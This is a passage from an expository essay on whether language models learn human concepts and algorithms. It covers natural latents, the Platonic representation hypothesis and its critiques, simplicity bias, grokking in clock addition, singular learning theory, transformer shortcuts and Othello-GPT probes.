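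- mediation: *p*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *p*(*X*₁ | Λ) *p*(*X*₂ | Λ)
- redundancy: *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ *ε* and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ *ε*

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*₁, and *ε* is a small allowed error. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Other facts about the coin satisfy only one:

| Variable | Makes the halves independent? | Recoverable from either half? |
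|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Which side comes up more often | No | Nearly always |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No |

Any variable that makes the two halves independent must contain everything they have in common, including any fact that one can recover from either half. So any variable that satisfies redundancy is a function of any variable that satisfies mediation. For example, someone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always say which side will come up more often.

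The translation theorem follows from this. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each uses a latent variable that makes the two independent. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part is the result above. For the "only if" part, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially makes the two independent. Alice's variable would have to be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so hers would have to be a function of *X*₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

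The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the other, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with one bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

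### What the translation theorem leaves open

The two forecasters of die rolls predict equally well, but one keeps a running estimate of the bias and the other keeps the full record of past rolls. By the theorem, the bias is a function of the record, so the first forecaster's concept can be translated into the second's terms, but the second may never calculate it. Similarly, a human concept could be a function of a language model's activations without the model using it, and the function could be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell also give an informal argument that predictors tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the observations independent, so a predictor with limited room to pass information along should tend to represent it. This is plausible for a transformer, whose residual stream has a fixed size, but it isn't part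 of the proof.

Natural latents also don't have to exist. In a long letter, a reader can identify the language from any paragraph, so the language satisfies redundancy and should translate. But the writer might mention a sister's illness in only one paragraph, and the illness might still affect the tone of a later one. No one could infer the illness from the later paragraph alone, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two readers' ideas of it match. Much of what people want to know about a model's reasoning may be like the illness in this respect.

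The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but language models predict the next token far better than people do. In a discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a commenter pointed out that the theorems can fail when the agents agree only approximately, although a variant based on the lengths of programs still holds. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about things that people and models predict equally well than about regularities that only the model has learned.

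### Different sensors and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost always because the minds are similar, not because the world favours those abstractions. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept of blue. In the post's best example, a player moves a cursor around a grid of six by six pixels and flips pixels between black and white. If the player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, a short program for playing well will use the variable "top half". If the player scores for white pixels round the edge and black ones inside, the program will use "edge". The world, the player's view of it and the limit on program length are the same in both cases. Without the limit on length, a player could store the right action for each of the 36 pixels and use neither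 variable.

In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be Wentworth agrees that minds need to deal with mostly the same environment to learn the same concepts, but not that they need the same sensors or goals. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. In this account, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions, and a narrow or weak agent uses only some of them. Agents with different goals should converge on the same abstractions if their goals require general abilities and they acquire those abilities.

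The pixel game is too narrow to refute the hypothesis, since a player can win it without general ability. But this reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can blame any mismatch on a lack of ability. A convincing counterexample would need two broadly capable systems that faced the same environment and still used different variables. Language models come closer to that standard than the game does because they have to predict text on nearly every subject, though they learn about the world only through text unless their developers add images or sound.

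Yudkowsky's worry about concepts that depend on the thinker is a more specific version of the same objection. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he suggests that an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" because nothing inside it corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Another commenter replied that predicting people requires a model of what goes on inside them, so a good predictor should represent their values even if it doesn't share them. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting which mistakes students will make. This reply seems strong for language models, which are trained to predict what people write. If it is right, the fact that people wrote the training text matters most for the concepts that natural abstraction is least likely to cover.

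### Measuring agreement between networks

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like these shadows, and on this hypothesis, networks trained on either come to represent the real things that cast them.

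Two networks can store the same information in different directions, so comparing their activations number by number is no use. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model. The score for item *i* is

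*s*ᵢ = (number of neighbours that the two models share) / *k*

and the overall score is the average over all items. With 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA in this set-up. On average, then, the models share between one and two of an item's ten neighbours, which is well above chance but a long way from a common representation.

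The main evidence for the hypothesis was that language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and that among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best one. They also pointed to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find solutions with short descriptions.

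Later work has weakened the evidence considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Scores that compare all pairwise similarities at once are higher by chance when layers have more activations. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers to compare, and deeper networks have more, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

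Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and recompute the final score many times. If *τ* is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

*s*_cal = max((*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0)

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the neighbour score ignores distances, although the idealised argument for the hypothesis implies that distances should agree too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separated relations from distances at both local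 and global scales and concluded, as its subtitle "Structure over Geometry" indicates, that models converge more on relations than on distances.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be whatever vehicles happen to be in the collection, and both models will pick them for lack of anything closer. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs:

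| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 pairs | Score with 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models that both processed images, or both processed text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the size of the collections alone doesn't explain the collapse. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection and compared the nearest 1%, the agreement between vision and language was stable. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the neighbourhoods in Gröger and colleagues' test were coarse as well. Thin captions are only part of the explanation. Longer captions helped up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, but agreement then levelled off well below that between two vision models.

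It has also become doubtful that language models agree more with vision models as they become more able. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) did find evidence of convergence among networks that predict how a visual scene will change, with limits that depended on the networks' design.

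### What agreement between networks implies about people

Two networks can disagree on details without either being alien. In Koepke and colleagues' example, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. People understand both kinds of similarity. The networks differ in how much weight they give to each, as we would expect if sensors shape abstractions.

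High agreement between networks, however, would not make the variables they share human. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test accounts for chance alignment, but not for alignment that arises because the networks learned from similar material. Nearly all of these networks learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to publish. Their designs are also similar, and the language models agree with each other even on fine distinctions. Such networks could share an unfamiliar variable that helps with web text, just as many of them presumably detect broken Unicode. They could also stop agreeing with one another, and with people, on data from subjects that people know little about.

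### Comparing models' categories with people's

A more direct approach is to compare models with people. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object affects which properties people compare. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. With enough of these judgments, researchers can work out which properties people rely on without asking people to name them. The THINGS database has 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

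*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that account for people's similarity judgments. Some have simple names, such as "food-related" and "animal-related". Others have awkward ones, such as "wood-related or brown", "tools or elongated" and "oriented or many things". People evidently rely on some variables that have no tidy English name, so a model feature that is hard to name isn't necessarily alien.

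In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues reported giving the task to language models and to models that also handle images. The models' choices also fitted 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do for people. Chen Shani and colleagues found a more limited match that year, using psychologists' classic data on categories. The language models they studied formed broad categories that matched people's, but captured finer distinctions poorly, such as how typical an item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). They argued that models compress information more aggressively than people, who keep more nuance.

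The two results are compatible, because telling food from furniture is enough to get many random triplets right. A triplet of birds would be a harder test, but random draws from 1,854 varied objects rarely produce one. Du's result is therefore good evidence that models and people share broad categories, but weaker evidence that they share finer distinctions. Agreement between vision and language models also breaks down at roughly that level of detail.

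*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a model's internal representations instead of its answers. The similarities between concepts inside Llama 3 70B predicted people's odd-one-out choices, though less accurately than the estimated ceiling of about 68%, which was based on how much people agree with each other. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The model differed noticeably from people on visual dimensions. It had learned from text while the participants were looking at pictures, so this difference looks more like a result of the model's lack of vision than of an alien way of thinking.

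People's categories are also stable across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people organise 30 concepts by having them list features and, separately, judge which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The human results agreed across methods, while those from language models of the time depended more on the task. If that is still true of current models, a model that matches people's odd-one-out choices may group the same objects differently from people in other tasks, such as writing a story or planning a delivery.

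## Does training favour short algorithms, and can people follow them?

Huh and colleagues gave simplicity bias as one reason for networks to converge, and it might also lead models to human ways of thinking. If training tends to find the shortest algorithm that fits the data, and the shortest algorithms are the ones people use and teach, then models should compute much as people do. There is fairly good evidence that training favours short algorithms, at least in small networks. But for addition on a clock, the shortest algorithm is not the one people use and teach.

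### Measuring simplicity in bits

An algorithm's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language. On a clock with 113 hours, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Listing the answers to 30% of them, or 3,831 sums, in an agreed order takes about 26,000 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits per answer. The Python expression "(a+b)%113", where % gives the remainder after division, has nine characters of 8 bits each, so it takes 72 bits. It gives the answers to all 12,769 sums, including the 8,938 that aren't on the list.

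Most rules don't fit perfectly, so the sender also has to spend bits on whatever the rule fails to predict. The total cost of describing data *D* with a hypothesis *H* is

*L*(*H*) + log₂(1 / *p*(*D* | *H*))

The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest total of two terms. The first is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is small if the hypothesis gave the data a high probability. Extra detail in a hypothesis is worth having only if it reduces the second term by more bits than it adds to the first.

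A short rule that fits a lot of data is probably right, because there are so few short rules. Fewer than 2⁷³ programs, or about 10²², have 72 bits or less. A rule that is wrong about a tenth of all sums would pass 3,831 random checks with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁵, so almost certainly no program this short with that error rate would pass them all. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) uses this kind of counting to prove that if a short program generated the data, the shortest network that fits them will usually be right about new cases. In one example, the data are *n* random numbers up to *N*, each labelled as prime or not. The shortest network's error rate is then at most of the order of (ln *N*)/*n*, although nobody designed it to detect primes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the shortest network.

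The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*. No algorithm can calculate *K*(*f*) in general, so experiments use a stand-in, such as how far a compression method can shrink a list of the function's outputs.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a method of prediction. The method gives every program a starting weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them, and it predicts with the weighted average of all the programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a general guarantee that the total loss of such an average, in bits, exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most log₂(1/*w*), where *w* is that predictor's starting weight. If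 a 72-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the average will lose at most 72 bits on it, however long the sequence is.

Nobody can run this method. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor of zeros and ones that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence by always adding a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. Some program therefore predicts this sequence perfectly, but the original predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. A real network can therefore approximate Solomonoff's ideal at best, and we need experiments to find out whether it comes close.

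### Random networks compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a preference for simple functions in untrained networks. A network doesn't try programs in order of length, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Their main example had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. This gives 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

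If every function had been equally likely, they would never have seen the same one twice. In fact some came up again and again, and all of these had outputs that compressed well. The frequencies respected an upper bound of the form

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK̃*(*f*) + *b*)

where *K̃* is the estimated complexity, and *a* and *b* don't depend on the function. Extrapolating from the sample, Valle Pérez and colleagues put the gap between the most and the least likely functions at about 39 orders of magnitude. It is easy to see why at the simple end. A great many settings of the weights let one large number swamp everything else, and the network then answers "no" to every input. An irregular pattern of answers needs many weights to be just right.

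To test whether this bias matters in trained networks, Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used larger random starting weights, which in some networks make the behaviour more chaotic and complex functions more common. In the experiments in their 2023 preprint, networks with the normal bias and networks with the weakened bias learned the answers for 64 of the 128 inputs without error, then had to answer the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the first half, so a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the second. When the target was simple, the networks with the normal bias made far fewer errors than those with the weakened bias.

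The weakened networks still had a strong bias by ordinary standards, producing the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function, but they failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so ten more bits mean about a thousand times as many functions. Unless the probability of each function falls just as fast, the network is more likely to produce a complex one. In the normal networks, the fall in probability roughly cancels the growth in number. Neither kind of network did well on very complex targets, though, so the bias helps only to the extent that the functions to be learned in the real world are simple.

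These results are good evidence that networks favour simple functions, but they don't show which algorithm a network uses to compute a function. The 128 answers compress equally well whether the network reached them in a human way or a bizarre one. Researchers have to look inside the network to compare algorithms.

### Clock addition, step by step

The best-understood case is still the clock-arithmetic network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out its whole algorithm. Take 80 + 50, which is 130, or 17 on the clock. Once the network has added the angles for 80 and 50 at each of its frequencies (the values of *k*), it has to turn the result back into an answer. For each possible answer *c* it computes a score, which is highest when *c* is at the same place on the circle as the sum:

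cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This looks like a separate calculation for each of the 113 answers, but it isn't. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, school trigonometry gives

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The network already has the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). The values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) never change, so training can store them in the output weights. A single matrix multiplication then scores all the answers at once.

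With frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With frequency 40, one hour on the clock is a turn of 127 degrees, so 18 scores −0.61. But frequency 40 has near misses of its own. Forty-eight hours come to 48 × 40/113 turns, which is just short of 17 full turns, so the answer 65 is 48 hours out and still scores 0.998. Every frequency has near misses, but different frequencies have them in different places, so the network adds up the scores from several. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the totals for 80 + 50 are these:

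| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 40 | Sum of the network's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.61 | −1.97 |
| 65 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 2.14 |
| 33 | 0.63 | −0.52 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer beats 33, which ties with 1, so the correct answer wins comfortably.

Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network does this. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. When the researchers kept only the parts of the output that belonged to the five frequencies, the network's loss (prediction error) fell by 70%, so the rest had been noise. When they removed from the neurons' activations the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than guessing.

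This algorithm takes only a few lines to write down, but people use a different one. In Python, the ordinary method is shorter, at nine characters.

### How the rule displaced the memorised answers

The network memorised answers before it developed the trigonometric algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the sums, and it soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for parts of it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric circuit grew, but the network still got the unseen sums wrong. Its accuracy on them jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers.

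The network was already right about every training example, so the data alone can't explain why it changed. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point to weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights. The network minimises

prediction loss + (*α*/2)‖*θ*‖²

where ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of all the squared weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Once every answer is right, a network can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights. Training therefore strengthens the circuit that gets the most confidence out of a given amount of weight, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one. A circuit that memorises needs more weight for every extra example, and a general rule doesn't. Above some critical number of examples, the rule should be the more efficient of the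 two. It appears late because training takes longer to find it.

Varma and colleagues tested predictions made by this account. They took a network that had learned the rule and kept training it on a smaller set of sums. When the set was below the critical size, the network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on the other sums fell to almost nothing. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened. The account also implies that the two circuits should be evenly matched near the critical size. Out of 200 runs there, at least six settled at a middling accuracy (83% in one case). Because the account predicted effects nobody had seen before, it deserves more trust than one that only fits known results.

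Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly, and they suspect that some other effect of training pushes in the same direction. The account is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that grokking isn't confined to mathematical tasks. But the account is harder to apply to a language model, where many circuits contribute to each prediction and none of them gets everything right alone. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning, so there may be no sudden switch from one to another. Some facts, such as the capital of Chad, can't be worked out from a rule, so a model has to store them.

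### From small weights to short programs

Efficiency is about the size of weights rather than the number of bits, but the two are related. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layer again and again and store their weights to a fixed precision. As functions get more complex, the smallest total weight that can compute *f* grows like

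*K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*)

The logarithm appears because a weight carries information mainly through its position in the network, and picking out one position among *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits. If the formula held exactly, a function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest possible size. So a network with the smallest possible weights is close to the shortest possible program. But the theorem is about the best possible network, and training may stop at a worse one. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that drawing the weights at random in the usual way doesn't produce functions in the proportions that Solomonoff's weighting would give them.

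Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures simplicity in another way. It describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights and gradually shifts its belief towards those that fit the data. This learner favours solutions with plenty of room around them, where many slightly different settings work almost as well. If the loss near a solution is *w*², where *w* is a weight, then *w* can range from −0.01 to 0.01 while the loss stays within a tolerance of 0.0001. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. In general, the room is roughly proportional to *ε*^*λ* when the tolerance *ε* is small. The exponent *λ*, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, even though both have a single weight.

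Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how the learner trades this room against accuracy. For a solution with average loss *ℓ* on *n* examples, it minimises approximately

*nℓ* + *λ* ln *n*

Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example than an accurate one, but a *λ* lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to the crude solution's total penalty and the lower *λ* subtracts about 35, so the learner favours it. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 and the lower *λ* subtracts about 46, so the learner favours the accurate solution. If language models behave similarly, they may keep a rough version of a human concept wherever the data contain few cases that reveal its errors. This could partly explain why the models that Shani and colleagues tested matched people on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

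A program's *λ* depends on more than its length. *Simple versus Short* considers programs whose symbols the computer sometimes misreads. If a program gives the right answer even when the computer misreads one symbol, a small chance of error does it little harm, so more of the settings around it work almost as well. Between two equally long and equally accurate programs, the learner may therefore favour the one that corrects errors. *Simple versus Short* gives a possible example from transformers, where some attention heads act as backups for others. Nobody knows whether ordinary training favours such programs. If it does, researchers should expect models to contain backup parts, which make it harder to tell what any one part is for.

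Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, linked the theory back to description length by using the network's design to define the description language. In their code, a hypothesis gets a short description if a large share of the possible weight settings produces it, and the length of the model's description then grows as *λ* log *n*. They estimated *λ* for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and tested how well the same models could be compressed. Models with a higher *λ* tended to compress less well. When they compressed the models by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relation was nearly linear for much of training.

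All of this describes a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains real networks, doesn't necessarily arrive at the weights such a learner would prefer.

### Learning as a search for programs

Some researchers draw the bolder conclusion from results like these that deep learning may work because it is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for a simple program that explains the data. They use "program" to mean anything that builds a complicated operation out of small ones, each of which uses only a few inputs. The clock circuit and the image-recognition circuit for a dog's head both fit this description.

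The hypothesis would also explain a puzzling experiment that Valle Pérez and colleagues describe. Networks that learn to classify photographs, and do well on new ones, can also learn the same photographs with random labels in not much more time. Being able to memorise evidently doesn't stop them from finding a better solution when one exists. A fairly short program can produce the true labels, while random labels can only be learned as a long list.

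The hypothesis has large gaps, which its supporters admit. Complete accounts of a trained network's algorithm are rare, and the clock network may be unusually readable because it is so shallow and its training penalised large weights so heavily. Networks that look messy to researchers could still contain programs. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that was running old video games, and they couldn't work out how it processed information, although it was executing a program. Their study shows that these methods can miss a program, but it isn't evidence that networks contain one.

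It is also unclear what it would mean for a network to contain one program rather than another. Weights vary continuously, so one can move in tiny steps from a network that memorises to one that applies a rule, with no single step at which the program changes. Even simplified versions of Solomonoff's method take exponentially long to search for short programs, and nobody has explained how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the loss, could search so much faster.

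Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not be able to follow the programs. Networks might build them from basic operations that look strange to us, like the rotations the clock network used.

### Short in which language?

The same function can have a short program in one language and a longer one in another. For any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B*,

*K*_A(*f*) ≤ *K*_B(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of a translator written in *A* that can run programs written in *B*. For a program of a billion bits the translator hardly matters. It matters a great deal for clock addition, since any translator is far longer than 72 bits. The expression "(a+b)%113" is so short because Python has addition and remainders built in.

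Any preference between hypotheses can be described as a preference for short ones. If a learner gives a hypothesis the weight *w*, we can define a language in which its description takes log₂(1/*w*) bits. So the claim that training favours short algorithms is empty until someone names the language. For this reason, Sterkenburg criticises the idea that Solomonoff's method justifies a preference for simplicity. The experiments on random networks avoid this objection because they used measures of complexity defined independently of the networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with several such measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for a function. A constant function seems to be simpler than a random one in any reasonable language. But we need to compare neat algorithms with each other, and which of those is simpler may depend on the language.

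The operations that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for networks. A person can hold only a few things in mind, but can carry out as many steps as they have patience for. A transformer can do thousands of multiplications in parallel, but has a fixed number of layers. The clock network had only one layer, and its input was 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 80 is more than 50. The human method depends on that order, because a person has to notice that a sum such as 130 is more than 112. The circle method handles all 113 symbols the same way. Rotations were plausibly easier for the network than the human procedure, but it isn't certain that this is why it learned to use trigonometry.

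### Many steps in a few layers

The same bias towards wide and shallow computation affects tasks that people do one step at a time. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and someone swaps the cups 1,024 times. A person follows the ball from swap to swap. A transformer could do the same with one layer per swap, but it would need 1,024 layers. It could instead use one layer to merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the cups, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at once. The next layer merges those rearrangements in pairs. After ten layers, only one rearrangement is left, and it gives the ball's final position. This method doesn't use the ball's position after swap 500, so a researcher who expected the model to track the ball would be looking for a variable that isn't part of the calculation.

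*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that gives the same results as the step-by-step one with far fewer layers. A network could always do this by memorising every possible sequence, but that would require an enormous width, so the paper looks for narrower shortcuts. It proves that pairwise merging provides one for any process with a fixed, finite set of states, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a large class of these processes, a constant number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. The constructions for this class use just two building blocks, a memory that can be reset and modular addition, so the clock network's task is relevant beyond that toy example. For instance, to find out whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of a switch, a model can count all the presses at once and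 check whether the total is odd.

Musat lists several proofs that a transformer can carry out any computation if it may write intermediate results as text and read them back. Current models with a long chain of thought can therefore follow the ball swap by swap, as a person would. They still have only a fixed number of layers for each token they write, so there is still pressure towards shortcuts within each step.

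People can understand these shortcuts, strange as they are. Merging swaps in pairs, for example, takes a minute to explain, and programmers use the same trick to spread work over many processors.

### Shared variables

The shortest rule for a single task may have little to do with the concept people have in mind. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution that appears to solve a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that happen to be reliable in the training data. A model that only had to sort film reviews as positive or negative could do quite well by looking for words such as "dreadful". People can understand this short rule, but it detects words rather than the reviewer's opinion, so it would fail on "dreadful weather, wonderful film".

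A language model has many tasks, however, and this changes which algorithm is shortest. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how to recognise a plural noun, and 50 different skills depend on it, such as choosing between "have" and "has" or between "it" and "they". Giving each skill its own detector takes 50,000 bits, while sharing one detector takes 2,000 if each skill needs 20 bits to refer to it. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours variables that are useful in many places. The same holds for opinions. A model that tracks the reviewer's opinion can use it to predict the star rating, the tone of the next sentence and whether the reviewer will recommend the film, while a list of gloomy words helps less with each.

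This seems to me the best argument that a simplicity bias would produce human variables, since people's concepts also have to serve many purposes. It supports the natural abstraction hypothesis without depending on it. But a variable has to be useful for the model's tasks, which include predicting server logs and garbled characters. The argument also applies more to variables than to algorithms. Sharing familiar numbers such as 80, 50 and 17 across tasks wouldn't make the network add them as we do.

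### Short programs that are hard to follow

A short program can be hard to understand even in a language that people know well. Compression removes whatever can be predicted from the rest of the program, including much of what helps a reader, such as descriptive names, worked examples and comments that restate what a line does. Web developers routinely shrink their code by replacing every name with a single letter and deleting the comments. The browser runs the shrunken code the same way, but even the person who wrote it will struggle to read it.

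Some programs are hard to understand even when people can read every line. One small Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, has five internal states and a table of ten instructions. Started on a blank tape, it runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. Anyone can check each step in a few seconds, but reading the table gives no hint of when the machine will stop, or whether it will.

But long descriptions can be easy to follow. The memorised sums that training removed from the clock network would fill a table of 3,831 rows, each of them easy to read. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* describes a similar trade-off in networks made of logical rules. In one test with noisy data, the deepest network seemed to generalise best, because pruning could remove more of its superfluous rules. However, its rules were harder to interpret than the flat lists that the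 shallower networks produced.

People can usually follow a compressed algorithm once the explanation is added back, as the worked example of 80 + 50 does for clock addition, but someone has to find that explanation first. Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, even though their network had only one layer and its task can be written in nine characters of Python.

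## Which human variables have been shown to drive a model's answers?

The best evidence that a model uses a human variable comes from changing that variable inside the model and seeing the answer change to match. One of the first convincing cases involved a board game rather than language.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board or the rules. Probes could still predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and editing the activations to represent a different board changed the predicted moves. But the probes had to be nonlinear, and the paper concluded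 that the representation seemed nonlinear "in an essential way". At the time, one could reasonably have thought that the network represented the board in a strange way of its own.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and others, showed that linear probes could read an Othello board from a model's activations when each square was labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", with "mine" meaning a disc of the player about to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of such probes rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones.

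A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. This is a version of "exclusive or", and no flat boundary can separate its cases, which is why linear probes for colour had failed. A linear probe for "black" can therefore fail on activations from which another linear probe reads "mine" almost perfectly. Storing whose disc it is also has an advantage over storing its colour, because the rules are the same for both colours and the network can then use one procedure for both players.

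The new labels made interventions simpler too. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and his colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer:

*h*_new = *h* + *α* *d*_mine

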